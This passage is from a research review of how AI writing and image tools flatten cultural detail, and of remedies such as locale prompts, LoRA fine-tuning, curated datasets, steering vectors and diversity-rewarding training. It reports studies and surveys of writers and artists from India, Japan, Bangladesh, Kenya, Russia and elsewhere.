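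Writers also have no unassisted version of the essay to compare with the assisted one. Suggestions often appear before a writer has finished forming a sentence, so the writer may not have an alternative in mind, and can't reliably recall one later. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), which examines how people misremember what they wrote with and without AI, explains that people find it harder to remember where an idea came from when their own material resembles someone else's. Accepting suggestions directly into a document, it adds, mixes the writer's material with the AI's.

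Even a large loss of cultural detail can be impossible to notice in a single text, and individual writers don't see the totals that would reveal it. Suppose 40 of 100 unaided essays about Diwali mention Lakshmi, and AI suggestions cut that to 20 of 100. Leaving her out would still seem normal, since 60 of the unaided essays don't mention her either. A reader who picks an essay without her from the combined pile and guesses that the writer used AI would be right only 57% of the time (80 out of 140).

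Some changes also happen out of sight, as when an image system rewrites a request without showing the user the new text.

### What people do notice

Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues ignored most of the AI's suggestions. They used the escape key to dismiss only about 60 of the more than 10,000 they rejected, and typed past the rest, mostly too quickly to have judged whether they were too American. The rejections therefore don't show that participants recognised and resisted the AI's defaults.

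The essays about public figures are better evidence, since Indians generally kept to the person they wanted to write about. Gao and colleagues also cite research in which some users felt that AI writing suggestions represented their culture or language poorly and that the designers had not had them in mind.

Three of the 19 people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed were persistently frustrated with the assistant. One thought the suggestions were "skewed in its agenda", and another found them unoriginal. The third, a trained writer, had planned to begin with an overview and objected when the AI went straight to examples. Training may help people spot an AI's defaults by giving them a clearer plan to compare the output with, but one trained writer isn't enough to show this. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' image workshops also objected to pictures of Western breakfasts, but they were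 making and discussing pictures in groups, which makes a recurring default easier to see.

Other writers expect AI to influence them even if they can't point to a particular change. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), people who received AI suggestions while writing thought the suggestions would affect their style and arguments even if they tried to avoid it. Some welcomed this influence when they were short of ideas and disliked it when they already knew what they wanted to say.

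The clearest evidence that users notice the change comes from an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people who let an AI do much of the writing felt that their essays were less in their own voice. The effect size was about 1.4, by a rough calculation from the published test, compared with about 0.5 for the difference in how creative they found their essays. People who used the AI only for information or advice rated their essays similarly to people without it.

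The heavy users were still satisfied with their essays, so people can notice a loss of voice without being unhappy with the result. They may not have cared much about an essay for a paid study. Nobody asked them whether their writing sounded less like that of their region or community.

Writers' sense of ownership is a poor measure of how much of a text came from the AI. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) tested suggestions that imitated each writer's style. Writers' ratings of ownership rose by about 0.43 points, and the share of AI text they used rose by about five percentage points. If an AI imitates a writer's tone but leaves out the specific things the writer knows, the writer may feel that the text is their own even though it has lost cultural detail.

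### Wrong content and changed style

The experiment with Indians and Americans suggests that people notice wrong content more readily than changed style. Indians rejected the wrong celebrity, but their emails lost most of the features a classifier had used to identify the writer's country. A writer can tell when a name is wrong, but a more American way of asking for leave may simply seem professional.

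Other evidence doesn't fit this division. The heavy users Abdulhai and colleagues studied noticed that their voice had changed, while many participants in the opinion experiments didn't notice that the content was one-sided. Bhat and colleagues also describe a participant who thought a suggestion was fine but rejected it to express the idea differently.

A better explanation may be that people notice a change when it conflicts with something they already have in mind, such as a name, a planned opening or a familiar way of addressing the boss. This would explain why a writer notices a wrong festival but not a missing chutney they hadn't yet thought of. Some people may also notice changes in style because they have strong habits of expression.

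Edits by the Japanese employees are slight evidence that users notice the change. The employees kept 90% of the indirect, apologetic draft that was closer to their own style and 87% of the direct one, a statistically significant difference. Sakai and colleagues suggest that writing too bluntly to a superior has worse social consequences in Japan, which may have led people to edit the direct draft more. But the difference was only about five words in a 150-word email, and the final emails were still much more direct than those the same people had written alone. Some may have sensed that the draft was too blunt without realizing how far it was from their usual style.

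### An experiment that would settle the question

The design by Sakai and colleagues is a good starting point because the same people wrote with and without AI. However, everyone wrote the unaided email first, so the effects of practice or tiredness could be mistaken for effects of the AI. A new experiment could have Indians and Americans each write eight short texts on topics including festivals, food and requests for leave. A computer would randomly choose which four came with suggestions and the order of all eight. Sakai and colleagues calculated that they needed 86 people per country to detect a medium-sized difference in how AI affected the two groups, and a smaller difference would require more.

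Some weeks before the essays, each participant would describe their festivals, meals and workplace habits in an interview in their preferred language. This would record what they knew before an AI suggested anything. Asking for a plan just before each essay would be simpler, but planning might itself protect participants from the AI's influence. Naaman tells Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI to avoid being influenced by it.

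Participants would also need a reason to care about the result. *Nonslop* (2026) points out that most studies implicitly reward people for accepting suggestions, which makes resistance hard to observe. A study that told participants a relative or colleague would read each text, and then sent it, would be closer to ordinary writing than one that paid a flat fee for 50 words.

To test whether users notice a cultural shift, a study should have participants write half their AI-assisted texts with an ordinary model and half with a model that reliably suggests details and phrasing from their own region. The second model is needed because participants might correctly report that a text sounds unlike them simply because it sounds like AI. If they object equally to both models, they have noticed the AI but not necessarily a cultural shift.

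A week after the last task, participants would see their own texts in random order, without being told which ones involved AI. The researchers would first ask participants what they would change, then how much each text sounded like them and whether anything was missing. Questions about culture should come last, since participants would otherwise know what to look for. Readers from the same region, also not told which texts involved AI, would mark specific details and judge whether the writing style was typical of the region.

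The unaided texts are necessary at this stage because some people will criticise anything they reread. If participants say that 70% of their AI-assisted texts sound unlike them, they have noticed very little if they say the same of 65% of their unaided texts, but they can clearly tell the difference if they say it of only 20%. The researchers could also check whether the texts participants flag are the ones in which the readers found the largest shifts.

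Finally, participants would see each text beside their earlier interview and could revise it. Those who restored missing details they hadn't mentioned in the interview had probably overlooked the loss. If participants had identified the loss but still left the text alone, they accepted the change, perhaps because they were writing to a foreign colleague who would not know what payasam is.

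## What this means for artists and writers with a distinctive cultural perspective

Artists and writers who sell their knowledge of a particular culture have more to lose from generic AI output than most users do, because the details that AI tends to leave out may be the reason people hire or read them. Three studies recorded what such artists thought of image generators, and several surveys asked creative professionals how the tools affect their work and income.

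### What the artists found

For eight weeks, artists, art historians and curators with ties to the Persian Gulf region experimented with AI tools and discussed the results. *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (Qadri, Mirowski and Denton, 2025) reports that the artists developed "hacks" to get culturally specific results. *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three artists did.

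One artist wanted to work protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" into Persian carpets and ceramics. The artist liked how the lettering in the generated pictures looked like part of the weave, but it was gibberish. It reminded a museum curator of 19th-century Orientalist painters, who used squiggles for the patterns on carpets. The artist decided the failure could be useful. If the AI was repeating an old Western habit, a work could "point it against itself" and remain a political act.

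The researchers, several of them from Google, recruited the three artists and three commentators through personal networks, and some participants helped write the paper. The project shows what experienced artists can do with the tools, but not how often the tools fail.

For *Collective Agency in Art-making*, Safir, Tahsin and colleagues spent nine months in 2024 with 45 people in Bangladesh. They held workshops with 26 students, architects and designers, and interviewed 14 artists who draw henna designs on skin or traditional patterns called alpana on floors and streets. They also held group discussions with five rickshaw painters.

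Architecture students in a study by Safir and colleagues said their ideas came from the houses, furniture and trees they had grown up with. They struggled to find inspiration in AI pictures, which had foreign-looking leaves and houses that "didn't feel like home". The study doesn't describe any way the students worked around this. A henna artist in the same study, however, regularly adapts foreign designs. For example, Indian henna often includes goddesses, and she changes these designs to suit her Muslim clients.

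Safir and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and through referrals from those participants. Participants needed only some awareness of generative AI, and the rickshaw painters had so little experience of it that the researchers explained it with picture cards. The painters' comments are better evidence of what they value in their own work than of what the tools can do.

*Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (de Groote and Riccio, 2026) reports on ten artists who each made up to ten pictures with Stable Diffusion 3. A Singaporean artist asked for "a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono" and got anime. Suspecting that the word "kimono" was the cause, the artist replaced it with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume". The new picture was realistic, but the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese to the artist.

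De Groote and Riccio don't say how they found the ten artists. They asked each one to choose a subject that AI would probably misrepresent or censor, so failures were bound to be common.

The three studies point to separate costs: extra work to correct the output, pressure on an artist's own style, and competition from cheap imitations.

### Extra work

An artist whose subject doesn't match the generator's defaults has to keep trying for longer than one whose subject does. A Chinese writer in the Stable Diffusion sessions wanted an image of men placing small cups of baijiu, a strong grain spirit, in front of a tombstone. The writer tried prompts in Chinese and longer descriptions, but the generator still handled the cups poorly and gave the men Western hairstyles.

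An Italian filmmaker had more success. The filmmaker knew from experience that AI tends to make southern Italy look like Tuscany, and so wrote a long description with wind farms, humid air and distant mountains. This method requires knowing both the place and the stereotype, which gives local artists an advantage over outsiders, but it still takes them time.

Fixing one stereotype could introduce another. An Italian games professional who asked for a female AI researcher kept getting polished white women. Adding "Japanese" changed the woman, but it also made it look dark outside the once-bright office, which the participant linked to a stereotype about overwork in Japan. Another participant asked for a tired café owner and got blonde women who smiled, but Gambian and Latin American women who looked serious. Each participant made only a few pictures, so some of these differences could be due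 to chance.

Correcting a picture was also harder in these sessions than it has to be, because the website generated a new one for every prompt. The artists couldn't keep a good background and change only the clothes. De Groote and Riccio chose the website because this limit would expose the artists' workarounds. Tools that edit an existing picture should save some of the work, although Seo and colleagues found that repeated edits can damage the picture.

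### Artists who use the errors

For some artists, an AI system's mistakes become part of the work. Morehshin Allahyari, an Iranian-born artist, wanted an AI to recreate portraits from Iran's Qajar dynasty, which ended in 1925. In that period, people admired women with moustaches and men with narrow waists. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), Allahyari explains that the system at first did not recognize the dynasty and produced rainbows when given the word "queer". Allahyari tried different prompts and source material. The art magazine BlackFlash describes the resulting series, *Moon-faced*, as working both with and against the archive of Qajar paintings.

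For *Blonde Braids Study*, a series about a persistent failure in Midjourney, Minne Atairu asked the model for Black women with very dark skin and blonde braided extensions. Many of the women it generated had lighter, caramel-coloured skin and wavy or unnaturally silky hair, according to OOA Gallery's *Beyond the Prompt*. Atairu concludes that the model associated "blonde" with white women's natural hair and hadn't learned how Black women use the word for extensions. Google's Imagen 3 made a cruder mistake, sometimes responding to "BOX BRAIDS" with grids.

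Linda Dounia asked image generators for pictures of Dakar and got mostly dirty streets and run-down buildings, unlike the city Dounia knew. Dounia now collects and labels local photographs and documents, and has trained small models on such material.

OOA Gallery specialises in contemporary African art, so it has a commercial interest in presenting such work as important, but its examples are specific enough to be useful. Treating AI's mistakes as a comment on its training data suits artists whose audience wants a critique of AI, but it doesn't help an illustrator whose client wants an accurate picture of her wedding dress.

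### Pressure on an artist's own style

AI can influence an artist's work before it produces anything. A Pakistani filmmaker in the Stable Diffusion sessions wanted a respectful picture of an Islamic religious figure. Fearing a caricature, the filmmaker left out the word "prophet" and described a silhouette on a sand dune, holding a camel's reins. One picture still put the camel's head in the person's hands. The filmmaker thought this might offend religious viewers by recalling the Battle of Karbala, where an army killed the Prophet Muhammad's grandson. Someone comparing the prompt with the picture would notice the misplaced head but wouldn't know that the filmmaker had switched to a safer subject.

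Artists who refuse to use AI may still have to work from AI-generated pictures. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, quote a 3D artist who doesn't use image generators but has had to start from AI pictures supplied by clients. If a client's picture contains clichés such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal, an Indian illustrator who wants them removed has to persuade the client.

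Image generators also have recognisable styles. In *Platform Vernaculars* (Varghese, 2025), visual professionals correctly identified pictures by Flux 82% of the time, Midjourney 78% and Stable Diffusion 71%. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time if those were the only three options. If an artist relies on one generator, colleagues may therefore recognise its style in the work before they recognise the artist's own.

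### Cheap imitations

The Bangladeshi rickshaw painters expected AI to copy the look of their work, perhaps easily. One senior painter thought it would miss the texture, which comes from three or four layers of paint and from adjusting the design to the available materials. A younger painter objected to people taking the work without paying, and said anyone who wants an original should commission one.

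Even a mediocre imitation can take a painter's customers. Someone who wants a phone wallpaper in the rickshaw style may not care about layers of paint, but a rickshaw owner still needs a person to paint the vehicle. One henna artist accepted that AI could copy her designs but said that henna was "never only about the designs". A bride sits still for hours while the artist works, and the artist sees this patience as preparation for married life. Artists who sell patterns are probably more at risk than those who sell a service or take part in a ceremony.

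Safir and colleagues argue that copyright and consent rules offer these artists little protection because the rules assume an individual author. Rickshaw painters learn a style over many years from a guru, and neighbours often paint alpana together, so no one person can license the tradition. The researchers propose that communities give consent and bargain over payment collectively.

A community that supplies more pictures for training might get more accurate depictions, but it would also make its style easier to copy. An art historian in the Persian Gulf project questioned whether AI should have complete information about Iran, and suggested that "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". One of the artists then imagined an archive that only certain people could use.

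### Will distinctive work gain or lose value?

Distinctive work may become more valuable as generic work becomes abundant, just as buyers already pay more for a hand-knotted carpet than for a machine-made one. But specialists could instead lose income if most buyers accept the generic version, either because they can't tell the difference or because they don't think it's worth paying more for.

The price of distinctive work could rise while the people who make it earn less, so a higher price wouldn't show that they are better off. Suppose an illustrator who specialises in Kerala sells ten book covers a year at $1,000 each, and seven of the ten publishers switch to AI. To keep the same income, the illustrator would have to charge the other three about $3,333 each. If they would pay only $2,000, the price of a cover would double, but the illustrator's income from covers would fall by 40%.

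Jiang and colleagues' survey of 378 visual artists contains some evidence for each prediction. Ninety per cent of respondents thought AI had reduced their opportunities to earn. Fifty-four per cent thought it had reduced their income, while 43% reported no clear effect. One art director had been fired. A graphic designer was living on a single freelance contract "so hyper specific it is difficult to replace". Specialist knowledge seems to have protected that contract, but not the rest of the designer's business.

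Other respondents had gained from the spread of AI. An illustrator and printmaker said it had brought in more customers, and another illustrator said that not using AI was part of why many clients came. Many conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell to the public. However, these buyers want work made by a person, which an artist can offer without a distinctive cultural perspective.

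The results also depend on the kind of client. One illustrator found that publishers discouraged AI while advertisers were less strict. Roughly a third of survey respondents said their superiors or clients encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said neither.

The survey provides little evidence about artists outside the West. Of the 372 people who gave a location, 218 lived in the United States, one lived in Africa and none lived in South Asia. Jiang and colleagues recruited 35 respondents through a convention and trusted contacts, and the other 343 through social media and online communities, where they asked for evidence such as a portfolio. They did not pay any respondents. They warn that a survey about AI's effects on work may attract people with strong, negative opinions. The reported effects on income are the artists' own judgments, not sales records.

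### Why surveys of creators disagree

Other surveys give a very different picture of how many professionals use AI and what they think of it. Beijing Daily's *最新报告：近九成创作者使用生成式人工智能，同质化成为普遍担忧* (2026) describes a report on China's cultural industries, released at the Communication University of China. The main results are:

| Survey | People | Recruitment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe | A convention, contacts and social media | 85% never use generative AI in their work |
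| Varghese | 430 survey respondents and 16 interviewed visual professionals | Not given in the abstract | 71.9% of professionals say AI enhances their creative abilities |
| Beijing Daily | Nearly 1,900 survey responses, from creators and consumers | Not given in the article | 89% of creators use generative AI |

The samples are too different to average meaningfully. The Chinese report covers fields such as short videos, online fiction, music and games, where AI may be more useful than in tattooing or illustration. Recruitment could also explain much of the difference, since a request that circulates among artists who oppose AI will reach many people who don't use it.

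Creators can use AI and still disapprove of its effects. In the Chinese survey, 88.8% of creators worried about similar content and low-quality AI work crowding out human work. Varghese reports that professionals viewed the tools largely positively, but also that 73% of pictures from neutral prompts showed Western-looking people. In the abstract, Varghese reports that professionals' techniques for countering the bias were 82% effective, without explaining how this was measured.

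The Chinese survey is the only one of the three with figures on audiences. It found that 25.3% of consumers clearly accepted AI content and nearly half were undecided. That leaves room for a market in human work, but people often accept things in practice that they hesitate to endorse in a survey.

None of these surveys compares what buyers pay for culturally specific work with what they pay for a generic version. Researchers could test this directly by showing book buyers two covers for a novel set in Kerala, one by a local illustrator and one by an AI, at several prices. Only some buyers would be told who made each cover. If buyers paid more for the local cover only when they were told who made it, they would be paying for its origin and not for details they could see.

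### Paying people to be original

If clients do reward distinctive work, people may use AI differently. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* with people recruited through Prolific. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group wrote alone, and the other half had to use a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini at least once.

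Within each half, the researchers randomly offered some people a bonus if their work was among the most original, and others a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality. They then measured how similar the texts in each group were.

Among people who wrote pitches with AI, the originality bonus made the texts more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly showed the same tendency, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Even with the bonus, people who used AI produced less varied work than people who wrote without it.

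Most of the variety seems to have come from people's own editing. In the median pitch, 87% of the phrasing came from the AI with the quality bonus and 67% with the originality bonus. Story writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, without a matching gain in variety. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because the researchers didn't randomly assign how people used the AI or how much experience they had with it.

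The experiment suggests that people whose clients pay for originality may benefit more from rewriting the AI's text than from writing better prompts. It also suggests that how clients choose what to pay for matters. A magazine that picks the most surprising pitch encourages writers to depart from the AI's draft, while a company that checks each text against a list of requirements gives them less reason to.

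However, only a limited number of people could win the originality bonus, while everyone who reached the standard could earn the other one, so competition itself may have caused part of the effect. Texts written under the originality bonus also scored somewhat lower on technical quality, but in several groups of texts with the same quality score, they were still more varied.

The study did not measure cultural style. A writer could make a camera pitch stand out by setting it on Mars or at a Bengali wedding, and either would earn the bonus. The bonus might even encourage exoticisation if the judges came from outside the culture and found a picturesque version of the wedding more original than an accurate one.

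### When judges expect a certain kind of authenticity

A similar concern arose after the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize in May 2026 with "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers soon alleged that AI had written the story, but Nazir says it is his own. The foundation behind the prize replied that the writers had "personally stated that no AI was used", according to AFP's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI*. The dispute was unresolved when Global Voices published *The serpent in the code* (2026) in early June.

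Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, argues that literary institutions have such fixed expectations of "authentic" postcolonial prose, including heavy atmosphere, hard labour and poverty, that a language model can reproduce it convincingly. Her argument partly applies no matter who wrote the story. Judges from the regions concerned can share these expectations, so a more diverse jury wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

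If Abushouk is right, some work that sells as culturally distinctive may be especially easy to imitate, because it gives outsiders what they already expect. Details they don't expect, such as the meat or fish that families in northern Kerala include in the Onam feast, should be harder to imitate. But a judge who doesn't know the festival may not realise such a detail is unusual, or may think it is a mistake.

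### Formal English mistaken for AI

Some writers have the opposite problem, and readers mistake their own style for a machine's. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang describes spending days on a proposal and then being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT.

Olang accepts the resemblance and traces it to Kenyan schools. Pupils had 40 minutes to write a composition in the exam at the end of primary school, and the mark could determine which secondary school they attended. Teachers taught them to open with a proverb, return to it at the end, and write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Olang connects this style to the formal English of British colonial officials and missionaries. Language models were also trained on a great deal of formal text, so Olang argues that ChatGPT writes like Kenyans, not the other way round.

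Linguistic research partly supports this explanation. The words ChatGPT overuses are often semi-formal and sound corporate or academic, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. This makes the confusion plausible, but it doesn't show that Kenyan writing is closer to ChatGPT's than American writing is. Researchers could test that by comparing AI essays with Kenyan and American school essays from before 2022.

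Detection software may make the same mistake as Olang's reader. According to Olang, many detectors look for words that are easy to predict from the ones before them (low perplexity) and for sentences of similar length. Kenyan teachers rewarded clear, evenly balanced sentences, which could score as artificial on both measures. Olang also cites research in which detectors were more likely to flag writing by non-native English speakers.

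Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* makes a similar argument about Nigeria. A lawyer in Lagos may write a long, balanced sentence to show seriousness, and an American editor may find it unnaturally formal. These articles explain how the mistake can happen, but Olang documents only one incident, so they don't show how common it is.

Suspicion of AI use creates extra work even for people who don't use AI. One artist in the survey by Jiang and colleagues records the making of most pieces to prove that a person made them. Global Voices reports a second-hand account of a Trinidadian secondary school student who adds deliberate mistakes to coursework so that an AI checker won't flag it, and then loses marks for the mistakes.

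Writers who don't want to be suspected of using AI may also start to write more casually. Olang objects that readers now treat errors, American colloquialisms and a conversational rhythm as signs of a human author. If writers in Nairobi or Lagos adopt these habits to seem human, their English will become more American even if they don't use AI.

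## What restores cultural detail, and at what cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the system where the user lives. When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", but it answers "green" if they mention Japan, where most pumpkins are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in seven models in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Many of their questions offered an American answer and a local one, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here".

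When questions were in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali but named no country, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 55% to 62% of the time, slightly better than chance. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" raised this to between 86% and 91%. A single local word, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, also closed most of the gap. The model already had much of the local knowledge, but the language of the question alone was not enough for it to use that knowledge reliably. Naming a country helps less when a model has learned little about a group, as with the inaccurate pictures of Rohingya people.

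### When the country's name brings a stereotype

Veselovsky and colleagues also had five models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without the sentence about where the user lived. The stories from all five were more alike when the prompt included that sentence. Average cosine similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o, an increase close to the margin of error. An AI judge also found the stories written with the sentence more stereotypical.

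Part of the increase in similarity is to be expected, since 30 stories set in Turkey have more in common than 30 set anywhere in the world. Nobody from the countries concerned judged the stories, so the finding about stereotypes needs checking. But it fits what happens with AI images, where naming Egypt in a prompt adds pyramids. A likely reason is that people in Ankara seldom call their breakfast "Turkish", so texts that use the word are often written to explain Turkey to outsiders.

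Naming the details in a prompt instead of the country leaves less for the model to fill in, but it takes the same extra work that artists do when their subjects don't match the model's default.

### Writing in another language

Using the local language can help a model recall local knowledge but make it worse at answering questions in general. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates these two effects in about 80 models and 13 places by comparing general questions with questions about local culture, each asked in English and in the local language.

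Suppose a model answers 80% of general questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili. On questions about Kenyan culture, it scores 50% in English and 40% in Swahili. The model scores 20 points lower in Swahili on general questions but only 10 points lower on Kenyan ones, so Swahili seems to give it a 10-point advantage in recalling Kenyan knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* reports this kind of advantage in nearly all settings.

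The Kenyan user in this example would still get more correct answers in English. Overall, the local language did better mainly when it had plenty of training data or the developer had adapted the model to it. Better training in a language could therefore make existing cultural knowledge easier to access, but a user can't do that by changing the prompt.

Writers can also give a model samples of their own work. These contain habits of phrasing that naming a country in the prompt doesn't convey, but they may not contain the facts a new text needs. Ten office emails won't describe how someone's family celebrates Onam. If the writer used AI for those emails, the samples will also contain some of the AI's style.

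### Adding local material to an image generator

A community that has suitable pictures can train an image generator on them. Retraining a whole generator is expensive because it contains billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in large tables. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of the tables:

new table = original table + (B × A)

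B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one, and multiplying them produces a table as large as the original. An original with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 96,000, about 1% as many. During training, a program adds random specks to the chosen pictures and adjusts A and B until the generator gets better at removing the specks. Users can switch the correction off or share it as a small file.

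In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) studied Shanghai's Haipai architecture, which combines Chinese and Western styles and came from an exchange that began when the city opened to foreign trade in 1843. They used LoRA to train a correction for the image generator FLUX.1 on 312 pictures. Then 18 people who had spent at least three years in Shanghai worked in pairs in virtual reality to build a street from memory. They described buildings aloud, a researcher typed the descriptions, and a second model turned the resulting pictures into 3D objects that the pair could move and resize.

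Without the correction, a student from Russia asked for a building in mixed Chinese and Western style with a warm street lamp, and got one with lanterns, exaggerated roof brackets and a lot of red. The student called it "too Western" and compared it to a building from the underworld. The ordinary generator had also disappointed another pair, but after switching to the LoRA version they asked simply for "a red restaurant" and got a two-storey building in an old Shanghai style that they liked.

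These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how much LoRA helped. Participants chose when to use it, and Yang and colleagues did not formally compare the two versions. People who switch after a bad result may also be pleased with almost any improvement.

The participants restored some details by hand. One pair added a steamer they remembered outside a breakfast shop and pushed the buildings together until the lane felt as crowded as it did in their memory. In another session, the generator produced a cat-shaped neon sign but not the building it was supposed to sit on. The pair liked the sign and made neon the style of their street, so the AI's mistake changed their plan. Yang and colleagues warn that such a system can shape people's memories as well as represent them.

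### A dataset for Russian culture

Covering a whole national culture takes far more material than covering one style of building. *CRAFT* (Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Sber AI, part of Russia's largest bank, adapted the image generator Kandinsky 3.1. They listed about 8,000 people, objects, films, foods and other subjects in 17 categories, searched the web for pictures of them, and ended up with about 200,000 captioned images.

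Training on the unfiltered pictures gave poor results, so people removed blurry and irrelevant ones. Automatic captions were also inadequate. An AI model described one picture as a cartoon character that looked like a pig, while a human captioner named the cartoon, *Orange Cow*, and two of its characters. People took an average of 4.5 minutes to write a caption and 5.2 minutes to correct an automatic one, so the team wrote them all from scratch. At that rate, writing 200,000 captions takes about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A second group then checked every caption. The training used 416 high-end processors.

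Twelve people then compared pictures for 120 prompts about Russian culture. They preferred the adapted generator to Midjourney 5.2, Stable Diffusion XL, the Russian model YaART and the older Kandinsky 2.2, and rated it about equal to DALL-E 3. However, the comparison did not include Kandinsky 3.1 without the adaptation, so some of the advantage may come from the newer base model. The paper compares the model before and after adaptation only through example pictures.

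Translation also brought back an English-language default. Vasilev and colleagues translated the Russian captions into English for training, and "cosmonaut" often became "astronaut". They report that most pictures of cosmonauts then showed an American flag.

### Who owns the material, and who decides what is authentic

In both projects, researchers made the main cultural decisions. Yang and colleagues chose the 312 pictures and acknowledge that their choice determined which buildings counted as Shanghai style. They suggest that residents help select the material in future. The instructions for the Russian dataset allowed pictures with elements of other post-Soviet cultures. That makes sense for pictures of the shared Soviet past, but a Georgian or Ukrainian might object to a national dish or costume being used to teach a model about Russia.

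The Russian team took its pictures, including film stills and paintings, from open sources on the internet. A picture being online doesn't mean that its maker, or a community that shares the tradition, agrees to its use in training. Local control would make it possible to ask for that agreement.

Letting the community decide doesn't produce a single answer either. Kiden and colleagues concluded from their workshops that members of a culture should judge pictures of it. When they tested this with evaluators from eight countries, people disagreed within communities as well as between them. In the Shanghai study, one participant thought the old alleyways were the authentic city and another preferred the modern metropolis. They compromised on a high-rise with some traditional Chinese elements, but a model trained on both views without labels might give everyone that compromise.

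The work continues after a model is trained. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers and specialists from eight projects in countries including India, Kenya and Colombia. The projects provide health advice, farming information, lessons and legal translations. Some retrain models, while others change only the instructions and information the models receive. The researchers found that having people to collect data, adapt the systems and check their output mattered more to the projects' success than technical expertise alone. Mistakes in these fields are more serious than in art, but a local image generator needs similar work to keep its pictures current as the culture changes.

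### What a product can ask for or reveal

Many writing tools suggest text without letting people write a prompt, so designers decide what the model knows about the user. Agarwal and colleagues propose "design with friction", in which users take a little time to set up a tool before using it. Users could provide writing samples or a short profile, or developers could tell the model where people will use the tool. The researchers did not test these ideas.

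A profile that stores "I live in India" probably has the same strengths and weaknesses as writing it in the prompt. The model might suggest dosa instead of pizza but still describe dosa as a tourist would. "India" also doesn't specify whether the writer is from Kerala or Punjab.

The closest test is the email experiment by Sakai and colleagues, where a draft in the usual style of the writer's country barely changed the average style of the emails. This supports matching a tool to its users. But everyone with the same task and draft type saw an identical draft, and most people kept nearly all of it. The researchers estimate that if one person's unaided email had one more marker of indirectness or politeness per 100 words than another's, their emails with AI differed by only about 0.07 markers per 100 words. Some of that narrowing would have happened without AI, because each person's style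 varies from email to email. Even so, a tool matched to a country's usual style could prevent Westernisation while making people within that country write more alike.

Writing samples might preserve more of those individual differences, but the designer would have to check that both specific details and tone survived. Switching to a locally adapted model might also help, although the gain from Sarvam-M was small.

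A tool could also show several suggestions at once, as in the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues. But those suggestions did not represent different cultures, and six phrases from one model could all be about family and joy. For a wedding picture, a tool could instead offer four different settings or first ask where the wedding takes place.

Image tools could also let users read and edit the rewritten prompt. In the Shanghai study, the tool added a viewing angle to each request, plus the words "Shanghai building" when it used LoRA, and participants could change these additions. On a commercial site, an Egyptian user could delete pyramids from the rewritten prompt before the image was generated. Some clichés would remain, because image generators also add their own.

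### Steering a model without naming a country

Developers can change a model's internal calculations as well as its instructions. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the numbers inside Gemma 2 9B while it processed questions with and without "I live in Turkey". They subtracted one average from the other and added the difference, called a steering vector, while the model wrote new answers. The table compares this method with giving no country and with stating one:

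| Language and country | Local answers: none / steered / stated | Similarity of stories: none / steered / stated |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali, Bangladesh | 62% / 78% / 88% | 0.367 / 0.359 / 0.400 |
| French, France | 60% / 67% / 90% | 0.341 / 0.352 / 0.374 |
| Russian, Russia | 55% / 74% / 86% | 0.265 / 0.283 / 0.312 |
| Turkish, Turkey | 56% / 70% / 91% | 0.396 / 0.411 / 0.434 |

Steering produced a quarter to two-thirds of the improvement that came from stating the country, with little or no loss of variety. The AI judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture. A version of the steering vector averaged over other countries still helped when the options came from several cultures, which is some evidence that steering does more than push the model away from the American answer. The method remains a laboratory technique, and people from these countries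 have not yet judged the stories.

### Rewarding variety in training

Ordinary preference training can turn a small majority into a near-certain answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, propose a method called DARLING that counteracts this by rewarding good answers more when they differ from the others. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is then:

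reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

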